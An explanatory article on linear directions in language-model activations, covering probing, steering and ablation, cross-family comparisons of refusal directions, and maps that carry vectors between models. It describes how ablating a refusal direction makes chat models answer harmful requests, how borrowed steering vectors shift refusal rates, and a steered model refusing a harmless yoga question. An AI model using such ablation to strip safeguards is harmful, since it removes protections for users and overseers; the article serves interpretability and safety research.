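# Safety-relevant directions that recur across language model families

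## Concepts as directions inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Along the way it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. In chat models from several developers, researchers have found a single direction in the space of activations along which refusal varies, and other directions for the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review or the persona in which the model answers. Safety researchers can use such a direction to monitor or change a behaviour through the model's activations. If every model has one, a safeguard designed for one model might work on others, and so might a method for removing safeguards. It is harder to determine whether the directions in different models are the same in any useful sense, and stating that question precisely requires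 some vocabulary.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. Layers then revise these lists one after another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, each list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network, the MLP, which works on each token's list separately. Neither part replaces the list. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

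x̃ = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

next x = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running list the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. Here, "activation" means the residual stream of one token at one layer, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

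The same paper points out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, which makes it harder to compare two models. Leaving aside some details of normalisation, one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with different internal numbers but identical behaviour. So the 17th entry of an activation has no special meaning, and two models could compute exactly the same thing with activations that look unrelated.

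### The claim about directions

The popular view is that a concept corresponds to a direction rather than a single entry. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues about word embeddings (king minus queen roughly equals man minus woman). It traces the idea's present popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The survey counts two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

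The strong version of the hypothesis holds that all the concepts a network uses are directions, and the weak version holds that some are. The strong version is false as stated, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version can't be falsified, because anyone can dismiss a counterexample by saying that the concept was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset.

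How researchers describe a concept can determine whether they find a direction for it. In one example, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the colour of each piece from its activations. A linear read-out was only 62–75% accurate at telling black from white, but 99% accurate at telling "mine" from "yours". The model did encode the information as a direction, but in terms of whose piece it was rather than its colour. Directions can also drift from layer to layer or between languages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

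### Finding, reading, adding and removing a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Take texts that have some property and texts that lack it, run both sets through the model, average the activations of each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract:

r = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Suppose each activation in a model had only two numbers, and these averaged (3, 1) for positive film reviews and (1, 1) for negative ones. Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives r = (2, 0). The second number, which might track the length of the review, cancels because it is the same in both averages. Dividing r by its magnitude gives the unit vector r̂ = (1, 0), which has the same direction.

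A probe uses a direction to detect the concept. Its score is the dot product r̂·x, which measures how far an activation x lies along the direction. A review at (2.5, 0.7) scores 2.5, which is above the halfway point between the class means, 2, so the probe would label it positive. The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. If two positive reviews score 3.5 and 2.5, and two negative ones score 2.7 and −0.7, the positive review scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

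Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs:

x + a·r

The number a sets the strength of the push, and a negative value reverses its direction. With a = 1, a negative review at (1.2, 0.7) moves to (3.2, 0.7), among the positive reviews, and the later layers work from that new position.

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

x − r̂(r̂·x)

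For the review at (2.5, 0.7), r̂·x is 2.5, so ablation subtracts (2.5, 0) and leaves (0, 0.7). Every review now has 0 as its first coordinate, so later layers can't use that coordinate to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. But 0 isn't necessarily neutral. In this example the negative reviews average 1 on that coordinate, so ablation puts every review below the negative average.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) use all of these formulas in a study of 13 chat models. They add the vector at only one layer but ablate it at every layer and every token, which prevents the model from writing to that direction. Both interventions work, but in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that the vector's length affects addition and not ablation. "The refusal direction"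 therefore means a displacement when the vector is added and a line when it is ablated.

### Why detection is not enough

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may not depend on that direction at all, or the probe may have detected something correlated with the concept, such as review length instead of sentiment in a dataset where happy customers write longer reviews.

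*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, uses the information that a working truth probe reads from its activations. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many small components, and ranked those components both by how much the probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's own true-or-false answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for components that only the probe relied on and 1% for random components. Part of what the probe read therefore affected the answers, but the probe's weights alone could not show which part.

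Correlated noise is another reason the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for steering the model. Suppose that the two numbers in the two-number model tend to rise and fall together within each class. A probe can then do better by subtracting some of the second number from the first, because that cancels shared noise. With equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the best probe points along (1, −0.5), even though the second number is unrelated to sentiment on average. This direction detects sentiment better than r does, but it is worse to add to the activations because it needlessly changes the second number. The general formula for the noise-cancelling direction is Σ⁻¹r, where Σ describes how activations vary and co-vary within a class.

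Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the effect in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model by testing directions in steps from the noise-cancelling direction to the difference in means. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2 when they compared truth probes that classified statements about equally well. In the 13B model, shifting activations along a difference in means from statements about cities moved the model's verdict on false statements 77% of the way to its verdict on true ones. Shifting them along the direction from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, moved it 13% of the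 way.

### Why interventions need controls

Steering and ablation are stronger tests because they change the activation and measure the effect on the model's behavior. But a large enough change to the activation in any direction will affect behavior, so the standard control is to repeat the experiment with a random direction of the same length.

In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 between random vectors and a direction for declining to answer in Qwen3-4B. It also reports that inserting the random vectors instead of that direction caused no clear systematic change in behaviour. This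 evidence comes from a single run.

Steering with a random direction can also change a model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The real direction had a much larger effect, between 18 and 34 points relative to the random one, but a single random vector evidently can't be assumed to have no effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a different check, in which it also ablates a direction that failed validation. If that changed the behaviour too, the ablation would be disturbing the model in some generic way.

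Beating random vectors is also a fairly weak test. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) took a direction against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen3-14B and compared it with 320 random directions, adjusting strengths so that each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. None of the 320 matched its effect. They then built another 320 by rerunning the original method with the positive and negative labels swapped at random within pairs. Four of these beat the real direction, enough to fail the preset threshold. This happened because shuffling had not removed the concept. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one, and all four that beat it were above 0.8. The failure therefore does not refute the direction, but the evidence for it rests on a comparison with random vectors, which are nearly perpendicular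 to it.

### Base models and chat models

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training then turns it into a chat model, using example conversations, judgements about which answers people prefer, and examples of requests to refuse. A chat model takes its input in a fixed template, with markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. Arditi and colleagues look for refusal at the markers just after the user's message, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet begun its reply.

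A direction that recurs across model families must come at least partly from pretraining if it already exists in the base models. If it appears only in the chat models, it may recur because the models had similar post-training.

### What it can mean for a direction to recur

"The same direction appears in different models" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

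Recurrence can mean that the same method finds a direction in each model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, computed differences in means separately in four chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, for seven behaviours including refusal and sycophancy. The learned directions clearly outperformed three kinds of control. The controls and fresh test data matter because, with a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions, some direction will almost always separate any two groups of texts, even if the grouping is meaningless.

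Recurrence can mean that the directions have the same causal effect. For example, ablating the refusal direction in each model stops that model from refusing. The size of the effect and the damage to other abilities may still differ a good deal between models. Raj concludes that the usable range of steering depends on the model, the behaviour and the layer.

Saying that a direction recurs in two models can mean that it stands in the same relation to other concepts in both. To test this, researchers can measure the angles between, for example, the refusal, sycophancy and hallucination directions in each model and compare the two sets. Arbitrary axes don't affect the comparison, because rotating a space doesn't change its angles. However, matching angles would not guarantee matching behaviour. Raj found that the angle between two directions only modestly predicted how steering one behaviour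 would change the other.

Finally, it can mean that a vector carried from one model works in another. Copying the numbers across is not enough. Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 entries per activation and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a vector from one does not fit the other. A Llama vector does fit Mistral 7B, which also has 4,096, but nothing makes the two models' axes line up. In a second two-number model, negative reviews might average (1, 1) and positive ones (1, 3). The recipe then gives (0, 2), and steering with that vector has the right effect, but adding the first model's (2, 0) does not change sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit a map between two models on neutral text before carrying anything over. They need different rules for probes and steering vectors because stretching an axis tenfold makes a displacement along it ten times larger, while a probe's weight on it must become ten times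 smaller to return the same score.

### How independent are separately trained models?

The recurrence of a direction across large language models is less impressive than it would be if the models had nothing in common. Developers draw on overlapping collections of web text, fine-tune on some of the same public datasets, and train on text generated by other models. Two sizes of one release are barely independent, successive generations from one developer are somewhat more independent, and models from different developers are more independent still, unless one of them was trained on the other's outputs.

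The overlap in training data could matter a great deal, because the data seem to influence which concepts become linear. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues in which relations that occur often in the training text, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not. Nobody has established that frequency is the cause. If it is, two models could share a direction simply because they were trained on the same web pages.

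The number of models therefore somewhat overstates the independent evidence. Luo and colleagues found the same geometric pattern in Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, but they say this is "not independent model-family replication". The 13 chat models in the refusal study come from only four developers. Some of the agreement between models may also come from testing them with the same examples. Raj used the same example pairs in all four models, and for five of the seven behaviours those pairs came from evaluations that a language model had written.

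## How to tell whether two models have the same direction

Two studies measured how similar refusal directions are across chat models, and their results look incompatible. Xu and Sheng's *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) found cosines near zero between eight separately trained models. Kim and Han's *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.79 between models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, across refusal and nine other behaviours. The gap is wider for refusal alone. Between Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, Xu and Sheng report −0.011 and Kim and Han report 0.90. Between Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the figures are 0.000 and 0.93.

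Both studies start from nearly the same vector, the average activation at the prompt's last token on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Xu and Sheng compare the raw vectors. Kim and Han first convert each vector into a description that doesn't depend on how the model's axes are oriented. This conversion is enough to explain how both results can hold.

### A refusal vector as a fingerprint

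Xu and Sheng wanted to trace a modified model back to the model it was built from. They ran about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through each model, took the difference in means between the two sets at every layer, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged over the middle 90% of layers. They report a mean absolute cosine below 0.01 between independent models. The 28 values they print average 0.0115, and the largest is 0.031, but the discrepancy hardly matters.

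Chance alone would produce numbers like these. Two random vectors with d entries have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.012 for d = 4,096, and the largest of 28 such cosines is typically around 0.035.

A raw cosine near zero does not show that the models have different refusal directions. As the previous section explained, rotating a model's residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves its behaviour unchanged. But after a random rotation of Llama 3.1, the cosine between the old and new refusal vectors would again be about 0.012 in size. We should therefore expect a raw cosine near zero both from unrelated models and from models that are identical except for their axes.

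Another problem is that activations in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B differ in length, so Xu and Sheng's dot product is undefined for that pair, and they don't explain what they did instead. Padding the shorter vector with zeros or truncating the longer one would make the calculation possible, but the result would probably be near zero whatever the models had in common.

Raw cosines do mean something when one model descends from another. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so the child keeps the parent's axes. Xu and Sheng compared seven parent models with modified versions of each:

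- Quantised versions, which store the weights at lower precision, had cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 with the parent.
- Versions with adapters (small trained additions to the weights) had 0.80 to 0.96.
- Fine-tuned versions had 0.68 to 0.93.
- Merges, which combine the weights of several models, had 0.67 to 0.79.

The paper states that standard derivatives exceed 0.80, but its own table includes a value of 0.67, which is still far above what chance would produce. The method picked the right parent family for all 76 derived models in the main test.

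Heavier modifications weakened the match. A pruned Llama 3.1 8B, with many of its weights removed, had cosines of only 0.29 to 0.34 with four other Llama derivatives. A version distilled from a DeepSeek model had cosines of 0.53 to 0.63 with the same four. Xu and Sheng say distillation gives lower cosines because it doesn't preserve the original parameters. But a cosine above 0.5 can't be a coincidence in 4,096 dimensions, so the distilled model must have kept a good part of Llama's axes, presumably because its training started from Llama's weights. A model trained from scratch on Llama's outputs would develop its own axes, so its cosine with Llama would probably be near zero however faithfully it copied Llama's refusals.

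Two models whose safety training had been deliberately broken scored 0.47 and 0.50. Xu and Sheng take this as a sign that the fingerprint is tied to safety behaviour. To show that, they would need to run the same comparison with a direction unrelated to safety, such as one for French text, which should also match between a parent model and its derivatives but not between unrelated models. If that direction's score stayed near 1 in the two broken models while the refusal vector's score fell to about 0.5, the drop would be specific to refusal.

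### Anchor coordinates

Kim and Han avoid the problem of arbitrary axes by describing a direction through its relation to a fixed set of texts, which they call anchors. This is a bit like locating a place by its bearings from several known towns instead of by a grid reference.

They run the same N anchor texts through each model and record the activation aᵢ of each text at a chosen layer. They subtract the average μ of all the anchor activations and scale what remains to length 1:

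âᵢ = (aᵢ − μ) / ‖aᵢ − μ‖

Then they take the dot product of each anchor vector with the direction of interest, which they have also scaled to a unit vector v̂. This gives a list of N numbers:

u = (â₁·v̂, â₂·v̂, …, â_N·v̂)

The cosine between the two lists measures how similar the two models' directions are. The lists have the same length even if the models have different widths. Rotating a model's axes turns the anchors and the direction together, so it doesn't change the list.

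Comparing raw vectors can miss a direction that two models share. Suppose model A has two numbers per activation and model B has three. B does exactly what A does, but its first number is always 0, its second is A's second, and its third is A's first. If refusal is (1, 0) in A, it is (0, 0, 1) in B. Comparing the raw vectors requires padding A's to (1, 0, 0), and their cosine similarity is then 0.

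In this example, three anchors lie at (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) in A after centring, and at (0, 0, 2), (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, −1) in B. Scaling them to length 1 and taking dot products with each model's refusal direction gives (1, −0.71, −0.71) in both models, so the anchor cosine is 1.

The procedure can also run in reverse. Kim and Han average the lists from several source models into one list c. They then build a vector for a new model by adding up that model's own anchor vectors, using the entries of c as weights:

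v_new = c₁â₁ + c₂â₂ + … + c_N·â_N

This requires only the anchor texts, not examples of the behaviour in the new model. It is only an approximate inverse, because with 300 anchors the result lies in a space of at most 299 dimensions, and any part of the original direction outside that space is lost.

### When an anchor cosine is too high

Each number in the list is, apart from scaling, the score one anchor text would get if someone used the direction as a probe. An anchor cosine therefore measures how similarly two probes score one particular set of texts, and it can be high even when the two directions are quite different.

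Suppose a single model has two-dimensional activations and four anchors, at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 are 45 degrees apart, so their true cosine is 0.707. Their cosines with the four anchors are (0.995, 0.995, −0.995, −0.995) and (0.77, 0.63, −0.63, −0.77), and the cosine between these two lists is 0.995. The lists are so similar because the anchors differ ten times as much along the first axis as along the second, so nearly all of each of these scores comes from the first axis. Even a direction whose true cosine with (1, 0) was only 0.1 would have an anchor cosine of 0.71.

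Real activations seem to be lopsided in this way. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fitted rotations between a model's activations on English claims and its activations on claims in other languages, using 750 claims and activations with at least 3,072 entries. Fitting on so few claims leaves at least three quarters of the dimensions undetermined, but those dimensions held at most 1.7% of a new activation.

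The chance level of 0.012 for raw vectors therefore doesn't apply to anchor cosines. If the anchors varied appreciably in only ten dimensions, two random directions would have an average anchor cosine of about 0.26 in absolute value. The proper baseline is the anchor cosine between different concepts in different models, such as refusal in Llama and sentiment in Qwen. If that baseline were 0.7, an average of 0.79 for matching concepts would be weak evidence of a shared direction.

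Kim and Han don't report this baseline. In their plot of the directions, most behaviours form separate clusters, with refusal near toxicity and mathematics near scientific reasoning, so anchor coordinates evidently don't make everything look alike. But the plot uses t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together and distorts longer distances, so it can't replace the missing baseline.

### What Kim and Han found

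The 300 anchors came from 15 benchmark collections, with 20 prompts from each. They included exam questions, film reviews, arithmetic problems and 80 prompts from safety tests. The five chat models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B. For each behaviour, Kim and Han used 100 pairs of texts to compute the direction and another 100 for testing.

To test detection, they trained a classifier on the anchor coordinates of prompts in four models and applied it to the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The table gives the average anchor cosines, calculated from the published values for each pair of models, next to the AUROC on the left-out models.

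| Behaviour | Texts contrasted | Cosine among Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC in those four | AUROC in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | harmful and harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic problems and non-maths exam questions | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Science | graduate science questions and non-science exam questions | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
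| Factuality | exam questions and opinion-survey questions | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Sycophancy | sycophantic and other examples | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | toxic comments and news reports | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment | positive and negative reviews | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Emotion | anger and joy | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Gender bias | biased and unbiased examples | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
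| Racial bias | biased and unbiased examples | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The AUROC, averaged over the ten behaviours, was 0.95 in the first four families and 0.74 in Gemma. In a harder test, identifying which of the ten behaviours a prompt belonged to, accuracy was 83% in the four families but only 16% in Gemma. Guessing would give 10%. In the four families, the refusal classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 on JailbreakBench and 0.96 on XSTest, two other collections of harmful and harmless requests. Kim and Han attribute the lower figure partly to some of JailbreakBench's harmless requests sounding harmful.

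The method doesn't need many anchors. With Mistral as the left-out model, 75 anchors gave an average AUROC of 0.952 and 300 gave 0.956.

For steering, they built a refusal vector for Mistral from the other four models and added it at strengths from −5 to +5. Their "refusal rate" is the share of replies that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled safe, so it would also count harmless replies that aren't refusals. The table shows how the rate changed between −5 and +5.

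| Requests | No steering | Borrowed vector | Mistral's own vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 81% | 64% → 86% | 58% → 89% | 79% → 82% |
| JailbreakBench | 33% | 22% → 65% | 10% → 54% | 40% → 47% |
| XSTest | 86% | 54% → 100% | 39% → 94% | 86% → 88% |

This is the best evidence in the study because it concerns Mistral's behavior, not just how its activations line up. The borrowed vector was nearly as effective as Mistral's own on JailbreakBench and about 70% as effective on WildJailbreak, the source of the examples Kim and Han used to compute the direction. On sentiment and emotion, it had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own vector. Neither vector had a consistent effect on the bias tests, and in mathematics, steering strongly in any direction, including a random one, ruined the answers.

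The control is weak, though. Kim and Han drew a single random vector, and on JailbreakBench it raised the rate above the unsteered 33% at both extremes. They didn't try steering refusal with borrowed vectors for other behaviours, which would have tested whether the effect is specific to refusal.

### How much the design contributes

Kim and Han chose one layer per model from seven candidate depths to maximise the cosine between matching directions in different families. Selecting layers this way will have raised the reported cosine of 0.79 by some amount. It also required labelled examples from every model, including the supposedly unseen one.

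Selecting the layers probably had only a small effect on detection. Using a layer five eighths of the way through every model instead gave an average AUROC of 0.907 over all five families, compared with 0.90 for the selected layers. The paper also reports that the cosines stay stable over a broad range of middle layers.

A more serious problem is that in four of the ten contrasts, the positive and negative texts differ in source as well as concept. A classifier that had only learned to tell internet comments from news reports would get a perfect score on toxicity. Factuality has the same weakness, since exam questions and survey questions differ in many ways. Toxicity, factuality, mathematics and science have a mean AUROC of about 0.99 in the first four families, compared with 0.92 for the six behaviours whose positive and negative texts come from one dataset.

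However, the mismatch doesn't seem to explain the cosines, which average 0.81 for the four mismatched contrasts and 0.78 for the other six. Refusal, the behaviour in dispute here, has texts from a single dataset and one of the highest cosines.

The choice of anchors may matter more for refusal, because 80 of the 300 anchors come from safety tests and another 40 from collections of toxic text. If harmfulness is therefore one of the main differences among the anchors, anchor coordinates will exaggerate it, as they exaggerated the first axis in the (±10, ±1) example. Two refusal directions that shared only a harmfulness component could then look almost identical. Repeating the comparison with anchors unrelated to safety would show how much this exaggeration increases the measured similarity.

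### Maps from one model to another

Another approach is to fit a map that converts one model's activations into the other's. Sadeghi and Becker run neutral texts through both models and look for a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b

They fit M by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large entries. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the vector δ becomes Mδ in the second model. A probe has to go through a map fitted in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c, because its job is to score activations. Substituting that into the probe's score gives

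w·h_A ≈ w·(N·h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant

so the probe w becomes Nᵀw. The texts for fitting the maps carry no labels for the concept. A carried direction can therefore work only if the map happens to connect the places where the two models encode it. Steering vectors tend to lose more of their effect than probes do, which is important for safety tools and comes up again later.

A map from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5 7B has nearly 15 million entries, so it can fit a few thousand texts very closely even if the models have little in common. This is why researchers test maps on texts they didn't use for fitting. They can also allow only rotations, which can't stretch one axis relative to another. The best rotation minimises

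Σ ‖R·aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the centred activations of text i in the two models. There is an exact solution, known as orthogonal Procrustes. One puts the activations into matrices A and B with a row for each text, decomposes BᵀA into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation (UΣVᵀ), and discards the stretch to get R = UVᵀ. For models of different width, R acts as a rotation only on a subspace that the fit matches between them.

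Rotations work surprisingly well for aligning the activations of two models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tried to match texts between language models trained separately on different languages. Comparing the raw activations found the matching text 0.2% of the time, and comparing them after a single rotation found it 88.7% of the time. More flexible maps had a lower average error but were worse at finding the matching text. Evidently, a map can reduce the error by stretching the activations and still distort the angles that distinguish one text from another.

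Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed for each word the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. For pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. The rotated vectors had 92% of the steering effect of vectors transferred by the best linear map. Their comparisons also included random directions, the receiving model's own vectors, and rotations fitted after shuffling which word went with which. The shuffled rotations are a particularly useful control because the fitting procedure has the same freedom but no true correspondence to find.

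They also compared the pattern of angles between words without fitting any map. On a scale where unrelated patterns score 0 and identical ones score 1, models from different families averaged 0.78 in late layers, and 0.002 when the words were shuffled. But the vectors that the models use to score words at the output gave 0.64 by themselves, so much of the agreement may come from how models arrange their vocabulary. The comparison used only base models and single words, so it makes a shared refusal direction more plausible but doesn't test for one.

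A map that works well overall may still fail to match individual concepts. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish "translation", converting one model's activations into another's, from "concept consistency", where concept 17, for example, is the same concept in both models. They trained sparse autoencoders on three image models for translation, consistency or both. Training for translation alone gave scores of 0.73 for translation and 0.22 for consistency. Training for consistency alone gave 0.14 for translation and 0.60 for consistency. At least in those models, training for one property did not reliably produce the other.

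Their framework also distinguishes matching the activations for each input from matching only the overall distribution of activations. When they trained for both translation and consistency but matched only distributions, the consistency score was 0. Adding true pairs for 1% of inputs raised it to 0.80. Two distributions can have the same shape even when individual inputs are matched wrongly, and a few true pairs are enough to prevent that. Anchor texts and neutral texts serve the same purpose in language models.

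### Is Gemma different, or is the measure wrong?

Kim and Han treat Gemma as a weaker member of the group and interpret its negative cosines for science and factuality as directions that point the opposite way. Those cosines could also be negative because Gemma's activations are stretched differently. Murphy and Brostow point out that later layers can undo any invertible linear change to the activations, which includes stretching some axes more than others as well as rotation. Such stretching changes the angles between directions, which anchor cosines measure.

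Suppose model A has anchors at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a concept that lies along (0.1, 1). Model B is the same except that it stores the first number ten times larger, and its later layers divide by ten. B's anchors are the lopsided ones from before, (±10, ±1), and the concept now lies along (1, 1). The two models behave identically, and the same recipe finds the concept in both, but the anchor cosine between them is 0.20. Gemma's average anchor cosine with the other four families is 0.19. The similarity of these two figures is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the example shows that two models can have the same concept even when their anchor cosine is that low.

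Cosines can be misleadingly low within a single model too. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, studied a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They compared the model's original scoring direction with one they fitted to a set of human preferences. The cosine was 0.012, the value expected for random vectors of that width, but the scores from the two directions had a correlation of 0.63. When they fitted preference directions to two separate halves of another set of users, the cosine was 0.37 and the correlation was 0.92. Two directions can differ greatly in dimensions where activations barely vary and still give similar scores.

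Some of Kim and Han's results suggest that the measure is at least part of the problem. A classifier trained on the other families had an AUROC of 0.83 on Gemma's factuality examples. If Gemma's factuality direction pointed the opposite way, the classifier should have ranked those examples backwards, with an AUROC below 0.5. A classifier trained on Gemma alone and tested on Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.92, not far below the 0.94 for one trained on Llama alone, although it did much worse on the ten-way test (47% against 80%). It probably could not have reached 0.92 on Mistral if Gemma lacked most of these directions.

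But Gemma stands out in other studies. Murphy and Brostow name Gemma 3 as the one notable outlier in their comparison of angles. Sadeghi and Becker found that within-class variance, averaged over dimensions, was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. Kim and Han scale every vector to length 1, so their anchor coordinates would cancel out a difference in scale that is uniform across dimensions, but not one that varies between them. We can't tell from an average over dimensions which kind of difference this is.

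So Gemma's activations probably have an unusual geometry, but that doesn't mean its concepts are unusual. One could check by dividing each main axis of variation among the anchors by its spread before computing the cosines. A more direct test would be to transfer a refusal vector from another model into Gemma and see whether Gemma refuses more. Kim and Han's steering tables don't include this test because they cover only Mistral.

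### The influence of the contrast texts

All these comparisons use the same texts for every model. Eldagla and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed who wrote the texts. They gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting answers for six concepts, then used each writer's texts separately to compute the concepts' directions in the same reward model. The average cosine between the two directions for a concept was 0.67. Directions from two halves of one writer's texts had a cosine of about 0.95, so sampling noise can't account for the difference.

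The cosine between the two directions varied a lot by concept. It was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, even though both sets of repetition texts looked correct on inspection. Someone who used one set to measure repetition and the other to steer it might steer the model the wrong way.

Part of what researchers call the refusal direction may come from peculiarities of the prompts, such as the topics or phrasing of the harmful ones. If researchers use the same prompts for every model, that part recurs too and raises the cosine between the models' directions, which complicates any claim that a direction recurs. One remedy is to compute the directions in the two models from different collections of requests. The cosine between the directions that these two collections produce in the same model then gives a realistic ceiling, which may be well below 1.

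### Criteria of sameness

The table lists kinds of evidence that two models share a direction, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the controls that each one needs.

| Evidence | Controls |
|---|---|
| The same recipe finds a working probe in each model. | Test texts from a different source; directions computed after shuffling the labels. |
| The two directions score the same texts alike, as a high anchor cosine indicates. | Cosines between different concepts; contrast texts by another writer; anchors unrelated to the concept. |
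| A probe carried from one model detects the concept in the other. | A map fitted on mismatched texts; carried probes for other concepts. |
| A carried steering vector changes the other model's behaviour in the same way. | Many random vectors and carried vectors for other concepts, all with an equal effect on unrelated text; the receiving model's own vector. |
| One rotation, fitted without the concepts in question, carries many of them, each with its own effect. | A rotation fitted on mismatched pairs; the best unrestricted linear map. |

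The order of the rows is only approximate, since success on one row doesn't guarantee success on the rows above it. The table omits the raw cosine between separately trained models because it would be near zero whether or not they shared the direction.

Comparison with other concepts is the control that researchers most often need and the easiest to leave out. Comparing a direction with random vectors shows only that the direction has some effect. If a sentiment vector transferred from another model also increased refusals, that would show that the refusal vector's effect wasn't specific to refusal. A direction for misalignment, discussed in a later section, failed a specificity control. Kim and Han's refusal vector reaches the fourth row in one receiving model, Mistral, but they haven't yet compared it with transferred vectors for other concepts.

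## Refusal directions in chat models

Xu and Sheng's refusal vectors and Kim and Han's both follow a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. The 2024 study covered 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. The harmful instructions came from four collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks.

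They ran two causal tests on each model. To test whether refusal depends on the direction, they ablated it and gave the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, nearly all of which the unmodified models refused. Ablation lowered the refusal rates, and the models produced replies that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled unsafe. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added the vector while the model processed 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The models, which normally answer such instructions, refused them. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

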